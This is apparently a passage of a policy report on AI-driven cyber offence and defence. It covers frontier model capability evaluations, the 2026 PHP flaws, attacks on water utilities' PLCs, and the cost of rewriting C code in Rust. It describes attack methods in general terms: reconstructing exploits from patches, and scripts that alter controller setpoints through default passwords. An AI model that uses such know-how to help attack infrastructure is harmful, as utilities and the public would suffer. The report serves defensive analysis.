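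OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest risk category. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI's test supports the rating by showing that the models can plan a new attack.

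AISI also tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, in terms of how long human experts need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, nearly a sixfold increase each year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, which is less than a threefold increase each year. Newer models have again outpaced its projections.

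### Exploiting flaws and finding them

An attacker usually has to find a flaw and then develop an exploit, a working method of using it. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined these two skills separately. It found that Mythos Preview had improved greatly at developing exploits but could not determine how much the model had improved at finding flaws.

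Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of exploit development. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were about equal, partly because some of the tests they cited used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and others relied on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum.

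No comparable benchmark measured how well models find flaws, so Epoch AI looked at the vulnerabilities that 21 organisations disclosed. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Spending on the search had also risen sharply, so the increase may not reflect a leap in ability. Anthropic's Project Glasswing alone offered up to $100 million of free model use. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as thorough a search. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, though recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it in a large program.

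Epoch AI also cites curl, where Mythos Preview found only one real vulnerability, a minor one, in code that other AI scanners had already searched. This supports the view that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, but curl is among the most heavily audited programs. A better model would have far more to find in a neglected library. Newer Claude models also did much better than older ones in Anthropic's test on logic bugs, which suggests that models have become better at finding flaws.

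Newer tests on real products combine both skills. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, sets challenges that require finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the "Easy" challenges, 30% of the "Medium" ones and 39% of the "Hard" ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for a model. But it improved on GPT-5.6 Sol by a large margin at all three levels, and this test doesn't depend on an artificial network.

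### How a patch can help attackers

A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, because anyone can compare the repaired program with the old one, and the difference is often only a few lines long. An attacker then only has to work out how to use the flaw against people who haven't installed the patch.

Epoch AI also found the clearest jump in exploit development. In two of the benchmarks behind its index, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the model receives a description of a known flaw and must build an exploit, which is close to the position of an attacker who has just studied a patch. Epoch AI concludes that if such models became widely available, owners would have to install patches much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The customary practice of withholding details for about 45 days after a patch would also protect users less, since a model might reconstruct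 many of those details from the patch.

Owners can't count on having time to install a patch before the first attack. In the PHP case of October 2026, attackers started before the patches were out.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Security companies found two flaws in PHP with the help of OpenAI's models. *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*, by Calif, one of those companies, says that a user reported a related fault in 2020, involving what PHP does when it runs out of memory. Auditors found the fault again in 2024, but nobody proved that an attacker could exploit it, so it stayed in the code. Calif's researchers found the first exploitable version around August 1, 2026, a few days after they began looking.

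They hadn't expected to find anything critical because, by their account, every AI lab had already searched PHP with its models. They succeeded because they based their questions on a similar flaw that Stefan Esser, a PHP security expert, had discovered in 2004. So a person with the right knowledge could still get more out of a model than a general search did. Being able to build an exploit also helped the defenders here, because proof of the danger finally got the fault fixed.

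Both flaws were memory-safety bugs. PHP programmers don't manage memory themselves, but the interpreter that runs their programs is written in C. *Picking apart PHP2Shell* (AndrewMohawk, 2026) explains that one flaw left an internal array half built and later treated it as complete. The other kept a memory address after the request that owned the memory had ended, a form of use-after-free. Either flaw could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in.

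Safe Rust forbids both mistakes, but a Rust version of PHP might still have been vulnerable. A fast interpreter would probably contain some unsafe code, and badly timed interruptions caused some of the bugs that Microsoft found in Rust's standard library.

PHP's maintainers released the fixes on October 21, nearly 12 weeks after the discovery. Word of the flaws had already leaked. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the release. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies also saw attempts before the release. Some of the early attempts may not have come from the leak, since an attacker could have found the flaws independently, as Wiz did.

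OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) gives a more detailed count from the company's decoy servers, which it runs to observe attackers. The first suspicious request came about 16 hours before the fix. Over 48 hours, the decoys received attempts from nine internet addresses, one of which sent 269 requests. The decoys could only record these attempts, so they don't show whether the attacks would have worked on a real server. Nine addresses are also weak evidence for the description in Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) of an exploit that "ravages servers".

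By October 26, according to SC Media UK, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but there were no reports of mass exploitation. One likely reason is that an exploit had to match a particular server's memory layout, as AndrewMohawk found. Protections that security companies had prepared in advance probably also helped. Even so, TechTarget reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. InfoQ describes operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to check that it was installed.

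### How far behind open-weight models are

Companies that run the strongest models can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and ban customers. They lose most of these options with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. AISI's results with safeguards switched off are therefore a rough guide to what attackers could do once an open-weight model of similar ability is released.

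In mid-2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on tests of separate skills. But it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, on the cyber range The Last Ones. The range result is weaker evidence, because AISI has only a few ranges and a model may get stuck on one for reasons unrelated to hacking.

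If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched its April abilities between early August and early November 2026. AISI warns that its results don't predict this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances that open-weight developers might take longer to match. But AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it didn't try to get the best performance from them.

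Open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. A full-length attempt on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was a weaker attacker. Limits on chips would hardly stop an attacker who already had the weights and could run an attempt for $46.

### Attacks on real organisations, and the defenders' side

AI attacks outside the laboratory often require no new software flaw. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Rewriting the software in Rust would not have stopped a model from logging in with a valid password.

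Criminals also seem to rely on basic methods. On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The attackers used software designed for authorised security tests, along with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

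By early November, the surge in newly discovered flaws had not yet led to a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Developers were fixing flaws at a record rate, with more than 1,000 in the Linux kernel in a single month. These signs are encouraging, but attackers who already succeed with old weaknesses have little reason to spend effort on new ones, and they may change their methods once owners fix the easy problems. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

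The tests also leave out defenders who use the same models. AISI's ranges measure an AI attacker against a network with no AI defender, and only one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index measures defence (it asks models to write rules for detecting attacks). A company could have GPT-6.2 Astra attack its network first, at a median cost of $168 if the network resembled Zero Energy, and then fix the weaknesses it found. It could also have a model watch continuously for intruders. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the UK government is trying out frontier models in its cyber defence.

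Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can and that AI-enabled attacks will probably grow as a result. That seems right for the near future. An attacker's agent can crash a machine and move on, but a defender's agent that disconnects the wrong machine may stop a hospital's work. The defender will therefore want a person to approve each step, which makes its response slower than the attack.

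KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and install patches within hours. Owners can do both without rewriting software, but they can install a patch only if one exists and they can tolerate the downtime of a restart.

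## Getting safer software into critical infrastructure

A website's owner can often install a patch the day it appears, but a fix for a water pump's controller has to pass through several companies first, and the plant may then have to wait until it can switch the controller off. In *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (CyberScoop, 2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argue that AI companies can help find flaws and write patches, but that the real challenge is making sure the patches work and installing them on important systems without causing problems. They describe critical infrastructure systems as fragile, understaffed and required to run continuously.

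Better code would also not prevent some of the easiest attacks. The attackers who disrupted American water systems in July 2026 targeted controllers that anyone could reach from the internet.

### From a library to a pump controller

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and switches machinery such as pumps and valves. Its firmware, the manufacturer's built-in software, is usually written in C or C++ and handles jobs such as communication. A second program, written for the particular plant, controls when the pumps run. Engineers often write it in ladder logic, a graphical language that resembles a wiring diagram.

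Suppose the firmware includes a small web server that lets engineers check the controller from a browser, and the server uses an open-source encryption library. If the library's developers fix a buffer overflow or replace the whole library with a Rust version, the new code still has to go through many steps before it runs on the controller.

1. The developers release the new version. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and the two PHP flaws took nearly 12 weeks.
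2. A supplier adds the new version to the software it provides to device makers. The giflib flaw became public on March 18, 2026, and in July it was still exploitable in two older branches of Yocto, the Linux build system for devices.
3. The device maker builds new firmware for each affected model and tests it on the hardware.
4. If the controller has a safety function, such as stopping a pump before a pipe bursts, the maker updates the safety evidence and an assessor reviews it.
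5. The plant's operator, or a contractor who looks after its controls, tests the firmware with the plant's own program and equipment.
6. The operator waits for a maintenance window, because the controller usually has to restart.
7. A technician installs the firmware and checks that the plant's program still runs as before.

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), from the US National Security Agency and four other agencies, advises owners to test every update in a development environment first and to check that it works with other companies' equipment in the plant. A large utility may keep a spare controller for this testing, but a small utility may have only the one running its pumps.

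The delays add up because each step has to wait for the one before it. Suppose the first step takes two weeks and the second takes 15, roughly the shortest wait that fits the Yocto case. If the plant stops for maintenance once a year and the firmware arrives at a random time, it waits another 26 weeks on average. The total is 43 weeks, not counting any time for the device maker, the assessor or the operator's test. An AI system that wrote the original fix in an hour would save two of those weeks. If the test overran the annual stop by a few days, the fix would wait another year. These figures combine unrelated cases with an assumed schedule, so they don't predict the delay at any real plant. But faster patch writing helps much less here than it does for a website.

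AI may be able to shorten the later steps too. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests using digital twins, software models of real systems, to search for weaknesses. An operator could also rehearse an update on a digital twin.

An operator cannot start any of this until it knows what equipment it has, so the agencies put an inventory at the top of their list. They note that contractors may have remote access to a plant's controllers, and that the owner may not realise the controllers are exposed.

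### Old equipment and missing source code

A plant may keep a controller for decades, while offices replace their computers every few years. The agencies' advice covers Siemens controllers ranging from the S7-200, designed in the 1990s, to the much newer S7-1500.

A controller's firmware also has to fit the processor and memory that came with the device, whereas a company can move an office program to a faster computer. A Rust version may need more memory than the device has. The Rust compiler may also not support the hardware at all, as Arvinte and Cornelius warned about firmware in general.

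Some manufacturers have lost the source code of old products or gone out of business. The translation tools tested so far all start from source code, so an owner who has only the machine code can't use them. Newer controllers often accept only firmware with the manufacturer's digital signature, which blocks malicious firmware but also stops anyone except the manufacturer from supplying a repaired version. The owner then has to replace the device or add protection outside it.

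Owners may not know who made their controllers. In 2023 CISA warned of attacks on Unitronics controllers and noted that some are sold under other companies' names. An owner who searched for the name on the case could easily have missed the warning.

CSIS expects upgrades to utilities' old control systems to be expensive and to require some custom work. A solution built for one plant's unusual mix of equipment may be useful only there, whereas a patch to a popular software library can protect every program that uses it.

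### Safety certification and Rust

Makers of software whose failure could injure people usually have to follow a safety standard. They write down what the software must do, link each requirement to the code that meets it, and keep records of reviews and tests. An assessor then judges a particular version. Most of this evidence is still valid after a three-line repair, but a rewrite in Rust replaces all the code. The maker can then reuse the requirements and many of the tests, but has to repeat the reviews and the analysis of the code.

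The compiler needs evidence as well, because a faulty compiler can turn correct source code into a dangerous program. A "qualified" compiler comes with evidence that developers can rely on it for work under a given standard. According to Wallach, several vendors already sell Rust compilers qualified for cars and plan to expand to other industries.

| Use | Standard | Rust's position in Wallach's 2026 keynote |
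|---|---|---|
| Cars | ISO 26262 | Qualified versions on sale from several vendors |
| Aircraft | DO-178 | Planned |
| Rail | EN 50128 | Planned |
| Space | ECSS | Planned |

A qualified compiler removes one obstacle to using Rust in a safety system, but a manufacturer that has a language model translate its C code still needs the rest of the evidence to certify the program. Qualification also applies to a fixed version of the compiler, while the Rust project releases a new version every six weeks. A safety project may therefore still be waiting for a compiler bug fix long after other programmers have received it.

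Many ordinary pump controllers have no certified safety function, so certification won't delay every update. But the agencies list Siemens's F-series safety controllers among the targets of current attackers. These controllers respond when something else goes wrong, and certification makes them some of the slowest devices to update.

### What attackers did to water systems

In July 2026, attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the US water sector, in at least 12 states (SecureWorld, *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*, 2026). They usually targeted controllers connected directly to cellular modems. A coordinated intrusion knocked out controllers at more than 30 water systems in Minnesota (Stanciuc, *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack*, 2026).

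The attackers changed passwords to lock operators out and changed the controllers' network addresses to disconnect them. CISA says this led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) also lists flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. CISA nevertheless said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption.

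Memory-safe firmware would probably not have helped. Controllers are designed to let anyone with engineering access change passwords and network addresses, and a controller written entirely in safe Rust would do the same.

The agencies' Siemens advisory, AA26-231A, published on August 19, describes a different campaign, which affects six sectors, including water, energy and chemicals. The attackers use internet scanning services to find exposed controllers, and get into those that still have default passwords or little protection. They use AI to write scripts with snap7, an open-source library that communicates with Siemens controllers, and disguise the scripts as monitoring tools. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory, settings and ladder logic. The agencies think the attackers are studying particular plants and controller models so they can cause damage later.

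Suppose a controller stores the water level at which a pump should stop filling a tank. An attacker changes that level from four metres to nine, and the tank overflows. No memory error has occurred, and the firmware has worked as its programmers intended.

The attackers can also exploit known vulnerabilities in outdated firmware. Some of these may well be memory-safety bugs, which safe Rust would have prevented. But firmware that fixes them is already available, and a plant that hasn't installed it is unlikely to have installed a Rust version sooner. Tenable's *Frequently asked questions about the active threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) explains that no single patch can end the campaign because the attackers don't rely on a single flaw.

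Siemens was less alarmed than the agencies. A spokesperson told TechCentral.ie that the company had found no unknown vulnerabilities and no increase in attacks on its industrial products, though attackers were using new techniques against possible misconfigurations. The two accounts are compatible if the attackers are still mostly exploring, since a manufacturer may not hear about someone quietly reading data from a customer's controller. In its own bulletin, Siemens described intensifying threats to industrial systems and strongly recommended that customers take protective measures.

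The agencies say AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to attack industrial equipment. In the past, few criminals knew how these controllers communicate. But the scripts rely on public information and a free library, so attackers probably don't need a frontier model to write them. Limits on chips would do little against this campaign, though they might help against more skilled attacks.

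The remedies are not new either. In 2023, after attackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard got into the Unitronics controllers through default passwords, CISA said its recommended protections applied to every controller exposed to the internet. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, April 2026) reported attacks on more internet-facing controllers, including some made by Rockwell Automation. At least two and a half years after the first warning, attackers could still find more than 100 exposed systems in a single month. Taking a controller off the internet is much easier than replacing its firmware, so this record is a reason to doubt that rewritten software will spread quickly.

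### Protecting C code that stays in place

Owners and manufacturers have several ways to limit the harm from C code that nobody will rewrite.

| Protection | What it requires | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | An operating system that can confine a program | Limits what an attacker can reach from that program |
| Memory tagging | A recent chip and software that uses it | Halts most reads and writes in the wrong block |
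| CHERI | A special processor and recompiled software | Halts accesses outside a pointer's permitted range |
| Bounds checks added to C | Source code and new firmware | Stops most buffer overflows in the checked code |
| Network isolation | Changes to network equipment, more site visits | Keeps most remote attackers away |
| Manual operation | Hand controls and trained staff | Keeps some service going after an attack |

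A sandbox can keep an attacker who takes over an image decoder from reaching the rest of the computer, though it doesn't prevent memory errors. It can also slow the program down, which is partly why Google dropped the sandbox around giflib. Many small controllers run everything as one program, which leaves no natural place for a sandbox.

Memory tagging gives each block of memory a small number, its tag, and a pointer to that block carries the same number. When a program uses the pointer, the processor halts the program if the two numbers differ. Wallach says Arm and Apple's version is available in M5 Macs and the iPhone 17. It uses four-bit tags, so there are only 16 possible values. If the tags were random, a stray pointer would match the wrong block about once in 16 attempts. An attacker's chance of getting through at least once in *n* attempts would be 1 − (15/16)<sup>*n*</sup>, which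 passes 50% at the eleventh attempt.

Real attackers may succeed less often than that, because each failed attempt halts the program and may alert someone. A system can also give neighbouring blocks different tags, which catches any overflow that runs straight into the next block. But tagging won't detect an overflow from one field to another inside the same block, since both fields have the same tag.

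CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) doesn't depend on chance in this way. Its pointers record where their block of memory begins and ends, and the processor checks every access against those limits. In the password program from Wallach's keynote, a pointer to the eight-byte buffer would allow access to only those eight bytes, so the processor would block the write of a ninth byte before it changed `success`. Programmers can keep most of their C code, but they have to recompile it for a processor with CHERI.

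Compilers can add similar checks without a special processor, as they did with CodeMender's annotations in libwebp. Adding checks to a certified product has an advantage over rewriting it, because much of the existing evidence about its code should still apply. But the checks take some processing time, and a controller that must react within a few milliseconds may have little to spare.

Memory tagging, CHERI and added bounds checks all halt the program when a memory error occurs. The manufacturer has to decide what happens next, for example whether a pump stops, continues at its last speed or waits for the controller to restart. All three require new firmware or hardware, which has to reach plants through the same slow process as a rewrite, and none of them stops an attacker who knows the password.

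### Isolation and manual operation

Isolation protects even against an attacker who knows the password, as long as they are outside the plant. For Siemens controllers, the agencies recommend blocking the network port that the controllers use, separating the plant's network from the office network, and accepting connections only from approved engineering computers. They also suggest one-way gateways, which let measurements out of the plant but no commands in, so an operator at home can monitor the water level but can't change it.

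Most of this costs less than new controllers, but it takes away remote access, which lets a utility adjust a distant pump station over a cellular modem instead of sending someone to drive there. Isolation also makes patching harder, since a technician has to carry updates to the site, and a malicious file on the technician's laptop can still reach the isolated equipment. For remote access that a plant can't give up, the agencies recommend multi-factor authentication.

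A plant may also have to cut its remaining connections in an emergency. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) developed a guide with international partners on how to isolate vital control systems during an attack or a period of increased danger. CISA gives similar advice under the same name, CI Fortify. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA wants operators to be able to work in isolation "for weeks to months", and to practise replacing equipment or switching to manual control in case isolation fails. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* adds that operators should decide in advance which customers, such as military sites, they need to keep supplying.

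The July attacks provide some evidence for this approach. The FBI found that the damage depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation. It also depended on what the controller did, because losing one that only reports measurements is less serious than losing one that runs a pump. Manual operation suits a small waterworks better than an electricity grid, where equipment has to respond faster than people can. Even a utility that could run its pumps by hand may no longer employ enough people to do so if it automated them to save money.

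### Idaho National Laboratory's case for less digital dependence

Micah Steffenson, who manages research on cyber-enabled sabotage at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, wants to go further. He compares digital defence to a treadmill in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*. For thirty years, defenders have caught up with attackers' new methods because the gap was always small enough to close. AI may open gaps too quickly for that. He thinks Project Glasswing may give defenders more time but won't change the pattern.

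Steffenson proposes limiting what an attacker can reach, however skilled that attacker is. In the laboratory's method, engineers first identify the functions that must not fail and work out exactly how the plant delivers them. They then redesign the plant so that no digital command can cause the worst outcomes. For example, a mechanical relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever command the controller sends to the pump, so an attacker could still interrupt the service but couldn't burst the main.

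This argument is strong where the danger is physical. A relief valve doesn't need a patch when next year's models get better at hacking, and the engineer doesn't have to know which flaws the firmware contains. The argument is weaker for hospital records or bank payments, which exist only as data and have no mechanical substitute.

Steffenson also argues that redesign is becoming competitive on cost, because spending on tools, analysts and monitoring never ends while redesign is a one-time investment, but he gives no figures. "One-time" is probably too optimistic, because plants change and someone has to check that new connections haven't undone the protection. He admits that the companies most exposed to sabotage have strong short-term reasons to stay connected, because connection is cheap and the value of resilience is hard to measure until a disaster. He doesn't suggest disconnecting everything,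 and he still considers ordinary cyber defence necessary.

### Roadmaps, purchasing rules and an open letter

In its 2023 paper on memory-safe roadmaps, CISA asked manufacturers to plan their own move away from memory-unsafe languages. In the passage that Wallach quotes, CISA encourages them to think about security earlier in development and concedes that some languages may require more work at the start. The request isn't binding, and the main obstacle to rewriting old software was a lack of money. Wallach still described the funding as insufficient in 2026. In January of that year, the Atlantic Council's *Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States* was still asking the government to support the adoption of DARPA's work on memory safety and formal methods. Roadmaps also mainly cover future products, so a manufacturer that follows one may leave its installed controllers unchanged.

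CSIS focuses on finding flaws, patching them quickly and using AI to watch for attacks. It wants leading technology companies to help write minimum security requirements for software. Six months after the requirements are ready, they would apply to everything the US government and its contractors buy. Purchasing rules can work because a supplier that improves a product for the government will often sell the same version to everyone else. But the rules have little influence on a town that isn't buying anything, or on a maker of pump controllers with no federal customers.

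CSIS wants Congress to require those owners to patch their software, or at least reward them for doing so, and to pay for work at utilities and other organisations that lack money and expertise. No single agency is in charge of all 16 critical infrastructure sectors. An executive order of June 2, 2026 put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for AI security tools and software flaws, but companies take part voluntarily.

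CSIS also supports a 30-day government review before a new frontier model is released, and says that a lead of several months over competitors should be used to fix vulnerabilities. It wants most organisations to harden their defences within months. That is realistic for software that updates itself, but a plant with one maintenance stop a year would usually miss the deadline and would need isolation or some other protection in the meantime.

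On August 27, 2026, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter with much the same message. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* says there is "a limited window" to strengthen defences before AI-enabled attacks become far more common. It asks every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses, and to use other protections where a patch would interrupt an essential service. It asks governments to pay for defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or money. It asks AI companies to provide model access, "significant funding" and practical help.

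The letter contains no deadlines, sums of money or binding commitments, so nobody can later show that a signatory broke its word. The EU has made some of these duties law. Software makers have had legal duties under its Cyber Resilience Act since September 11, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence treated as a leadership*.

Utilities had already asked for help. On August 5, after the attacks on water systems, the American Water Works Association wrote to the leaders of Congress that water utilities are "historically under-resourced" compared with other critical infrastructure (AWWA, 2026). Free access to a frontier model would be of limited use to a utility with nobody to act on the model's findings.

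Ji and Lohn regard restrictions on AI models as a temporary measure and defence as the only long-term solution. They want the government to take the lead by measuring how exposed the country is, testing how systems perform under attack and shortening recovery times. Regular measurements would also help the government decide when compute controls are no longer needed.

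## Estimates of cost and time, set against the time available

AI has made translating code so cheap that it adds little to the cost of a rewrite. Most of the money and time goes into checking the new program and getting people to use it.

### The Great Refactor

In August 2025 IFP published The Great Refactor, a plan by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry for rewriting open-source software on a national scale. It would translate 100 million lines of code into Rust before 2030 for about $100 million. That is as much code as 540 programs the size of curl. A nonprofit with a limited lifespan would do the work. Bradley and Sastry preferred a nonprofit to another DARPA programme because it could attract good engineers more easily, accept private money and change direction as AI improved.

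They would choose libraries that a lot of software depends on, that have little money or staff for security, and that have enough tests to check a translation. One of IFP's examples is Dnsmasq, a networking program found in most versions of Linux and many home routers. It had one main maintainer in 2017, when several buffer overflows were found in it. Few libraries meet all three conditions, because a lone volunteer seldom has time to write thorough tests. AI-written tests have since made this less of a problem for small libraries.

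The plan also relied on AI getting better. Bradley and Sastry saw little point in building elaborate translation tools when general models would probably solve many of the difficulties by themselves. They have been right so far. The 11-day rewrite of Bun came nine months later.

The budget shows how little of the cost is AI:

| Item | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Staff | $69.9 million |
| Grants to open-source maintainers | $10 million |
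| Rent, insurance, legal and other overheads | $8.25 million |
| AI use | $5 million |
| Outside security testing and bug bounties | $5 million |
| Total | $98.15 million |

AI would account for only 5% of the cost. The staff would include 15 Rust engineers to validate the translations, each responsible for about 1.3 million lines a year, or one line every five seconds over 1,800 working hours. They would have to rely on automated tests for most of the code and read only a sample.

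IFP estimates that the project would save about $2 billion. It assumes that an exploited vulnerability costs $4.8 million on average, that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000, that attackers exploit about 0.5% of vulnerabilities, and that 70% of vulnerabilities are memory-safety bugs. Preventing one memory-safety bug then saves, on average,

0.005 × $4,800,000 + $3,000 = $27,000.

To save $2 billion, the project would have to prevent about 74,000 memory-safety bugs. If these are 70% of all vulnerabilities, the 100 million lines must contain about 106,000 vulnerabilities, or roughly one per 1,000 lines. The proposal doesn't state this assumption, but it is not absurd. curl has 185,000 lines, and its developers confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in less than 11 months of 2026. The 70% figure is more doubtful, since only 14 of those 81 were memory-safety bugs. If the share were the same as in curl,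 the project would save just under $500 million.

Even that is five times the cost, and the project would break even if it delivered only 5% of the estimated $2 billion in benefits. A single bad flaw can also cost far more than the average. IFP estimates that cleaning up after Heartbleed cost $500 million or more. So the project looks like good value even on pessimistic assumptions, if people use the new libraries.

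IFP acknowledges that the project wouldn't solve the problem of organisations that install updates late or never. It also warns that tests may miss differences between the old and new programs and that maintainers may not know Rust.

Bradley and Sastry wanted the US government to provide $50–75 million, with technology companies contributing 30–40% of the total. In its January call for further project proposals, IFP (2026) reported that Bradley had obtained grants from IFP and other philanthropic funders "to explore founding a nonprofit" for this project. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the nonprofit had launched or that the government had funded it.

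Other funded work is much smaller. Canonical is funding a three-year PhD project that aims to translate hundreds of thousands of lines of C (Rudra, 2026, *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation*), less than 1% of the Great Refactor's target.

### From $1,000 a line to two cents

Published costs differ by a factor of more than 40,000:

| Project | Cost per original line | What the money covers |
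|---|---|---|
| Industry estimate quoted by Wallach | $1,000 | Rewriting old software, with no breakdown |
| Great Refactor | $1 | Staff, AI, grants and overheads (planned) |
| Bun | 31 cents | AI, at public prices |
| awk, translated by Reboot | 11 cents | AI |
| GNU bc, translated by Reboot | 6 cents | AI |
| Second Rust curl | 5 cents | What its creators say they spent |
| libgit2's command-line tool, translated by IDEAS | 2 cents | AI, before repairs |

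The figure of $1,000 a line comes from an industry estimate that rewriting one billion lines would cost $1 trillion. It is hard to reconcile with Bun, which Sumner thought three engineers could have rewritten by hand in a year. At an assumed $300,000 per engineer per year, that would be less than $2 a line. Proving the seL4 kernel correct took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, or roughly $690 a line at the same salary. The industry estimate may therefore apply to software that needs exceptionally strong evidence of correctness, or it may be too high.

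The lowest figures leave out most of the work. The two cents a line for libgit2 excludes repairs, which Arvinte and Cornelius report took another $6.50 of AI use and the eight hours of a developer's time. At $100 an hour, that would add less than a cent a line, but nobody knows what a fully checked version would cost.

The $8,600 for curl excludes the cost of later upkeep and of the tests and documentation that Stenberg and his colleagues had already produced. The Reboot figures are for two small programs, a text-processing tool and a calculator, whose translations passed all the tests Wang and colleagues supplied. Reboot's translations generally did worse on unseen tests, and fixing those failures would add to the cost.

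Reviewing the code costs far more than generating it. If a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour and costs $100 an hour, review costs 50 cents a line, about 11 times the per-line cost of the curl rewrite. At that rate, reviewing 100 million lines would take nearly 280 person-years. The Great Refactor's Rust engineers would have 75 person-years between them.

Translation itself is still getting cheaper. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) describes Rustine, a tool that translated C projects for an average of 48 cents each. One of them, the compression program zopfli, cost 71 cents, compared with about $800 using an earlier tool, Syzygy. With the more expensive model GPT-4o, Rustine's translation of zopfli would have cost about $11. Further savings on translation will hardly change the total cost, because nearly all of it is already for human labor.

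### A simple timing model

A system is protected in time if

*t* + *c* + *a* + *i* < *w*,

where *t* is the time needed to translate the program, *c* the time to check it, *a* the time for distributors or manufacturers to adopt the new version, and *i* the time for owners to install it. The time before attackers have AI comparable to the defenders' is *w*.

This example compares a 20,000-line image library with the firmware of a plant controller. The library has active maintainers and good tests, and it runs mostly on servers that update automatically. All the values below are assumptions, chosen to be reasonable given earlier cases.

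| Step | Internet library | Plant controller |
|---|---|---|
| Translation (*t*) | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Checking (*c*) | 6 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Adoption (*a*) | 13 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Installation (*i*) | 4 weeks | 78 weeks |
| Total | 24 weeks | 132 weeks |

For the library, 13 weeks is the average wait for the next release of a Linux distribution that, like Ubuntu, comes out twice a year. Checking the controller takes longer because the manufacturer has to test the firmware on real hardware and may have to update safety evidence. The 78 weeks for installation are based on the assumptions that each plant stops for maintenance once a year and that half the plants skip the update at any given stop. A plant then waits an average of 26 weeks for its first stop and another 52 weeks because of skipped updates.

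Suppose *w* is 26 weeks, which is within AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The library would then be finished two weeks early and the controller two years late. Adoption takes more than half the library's time, and installation takes more than half the controller's. Instantaneous translation would save only one week on the library and two on the controller.

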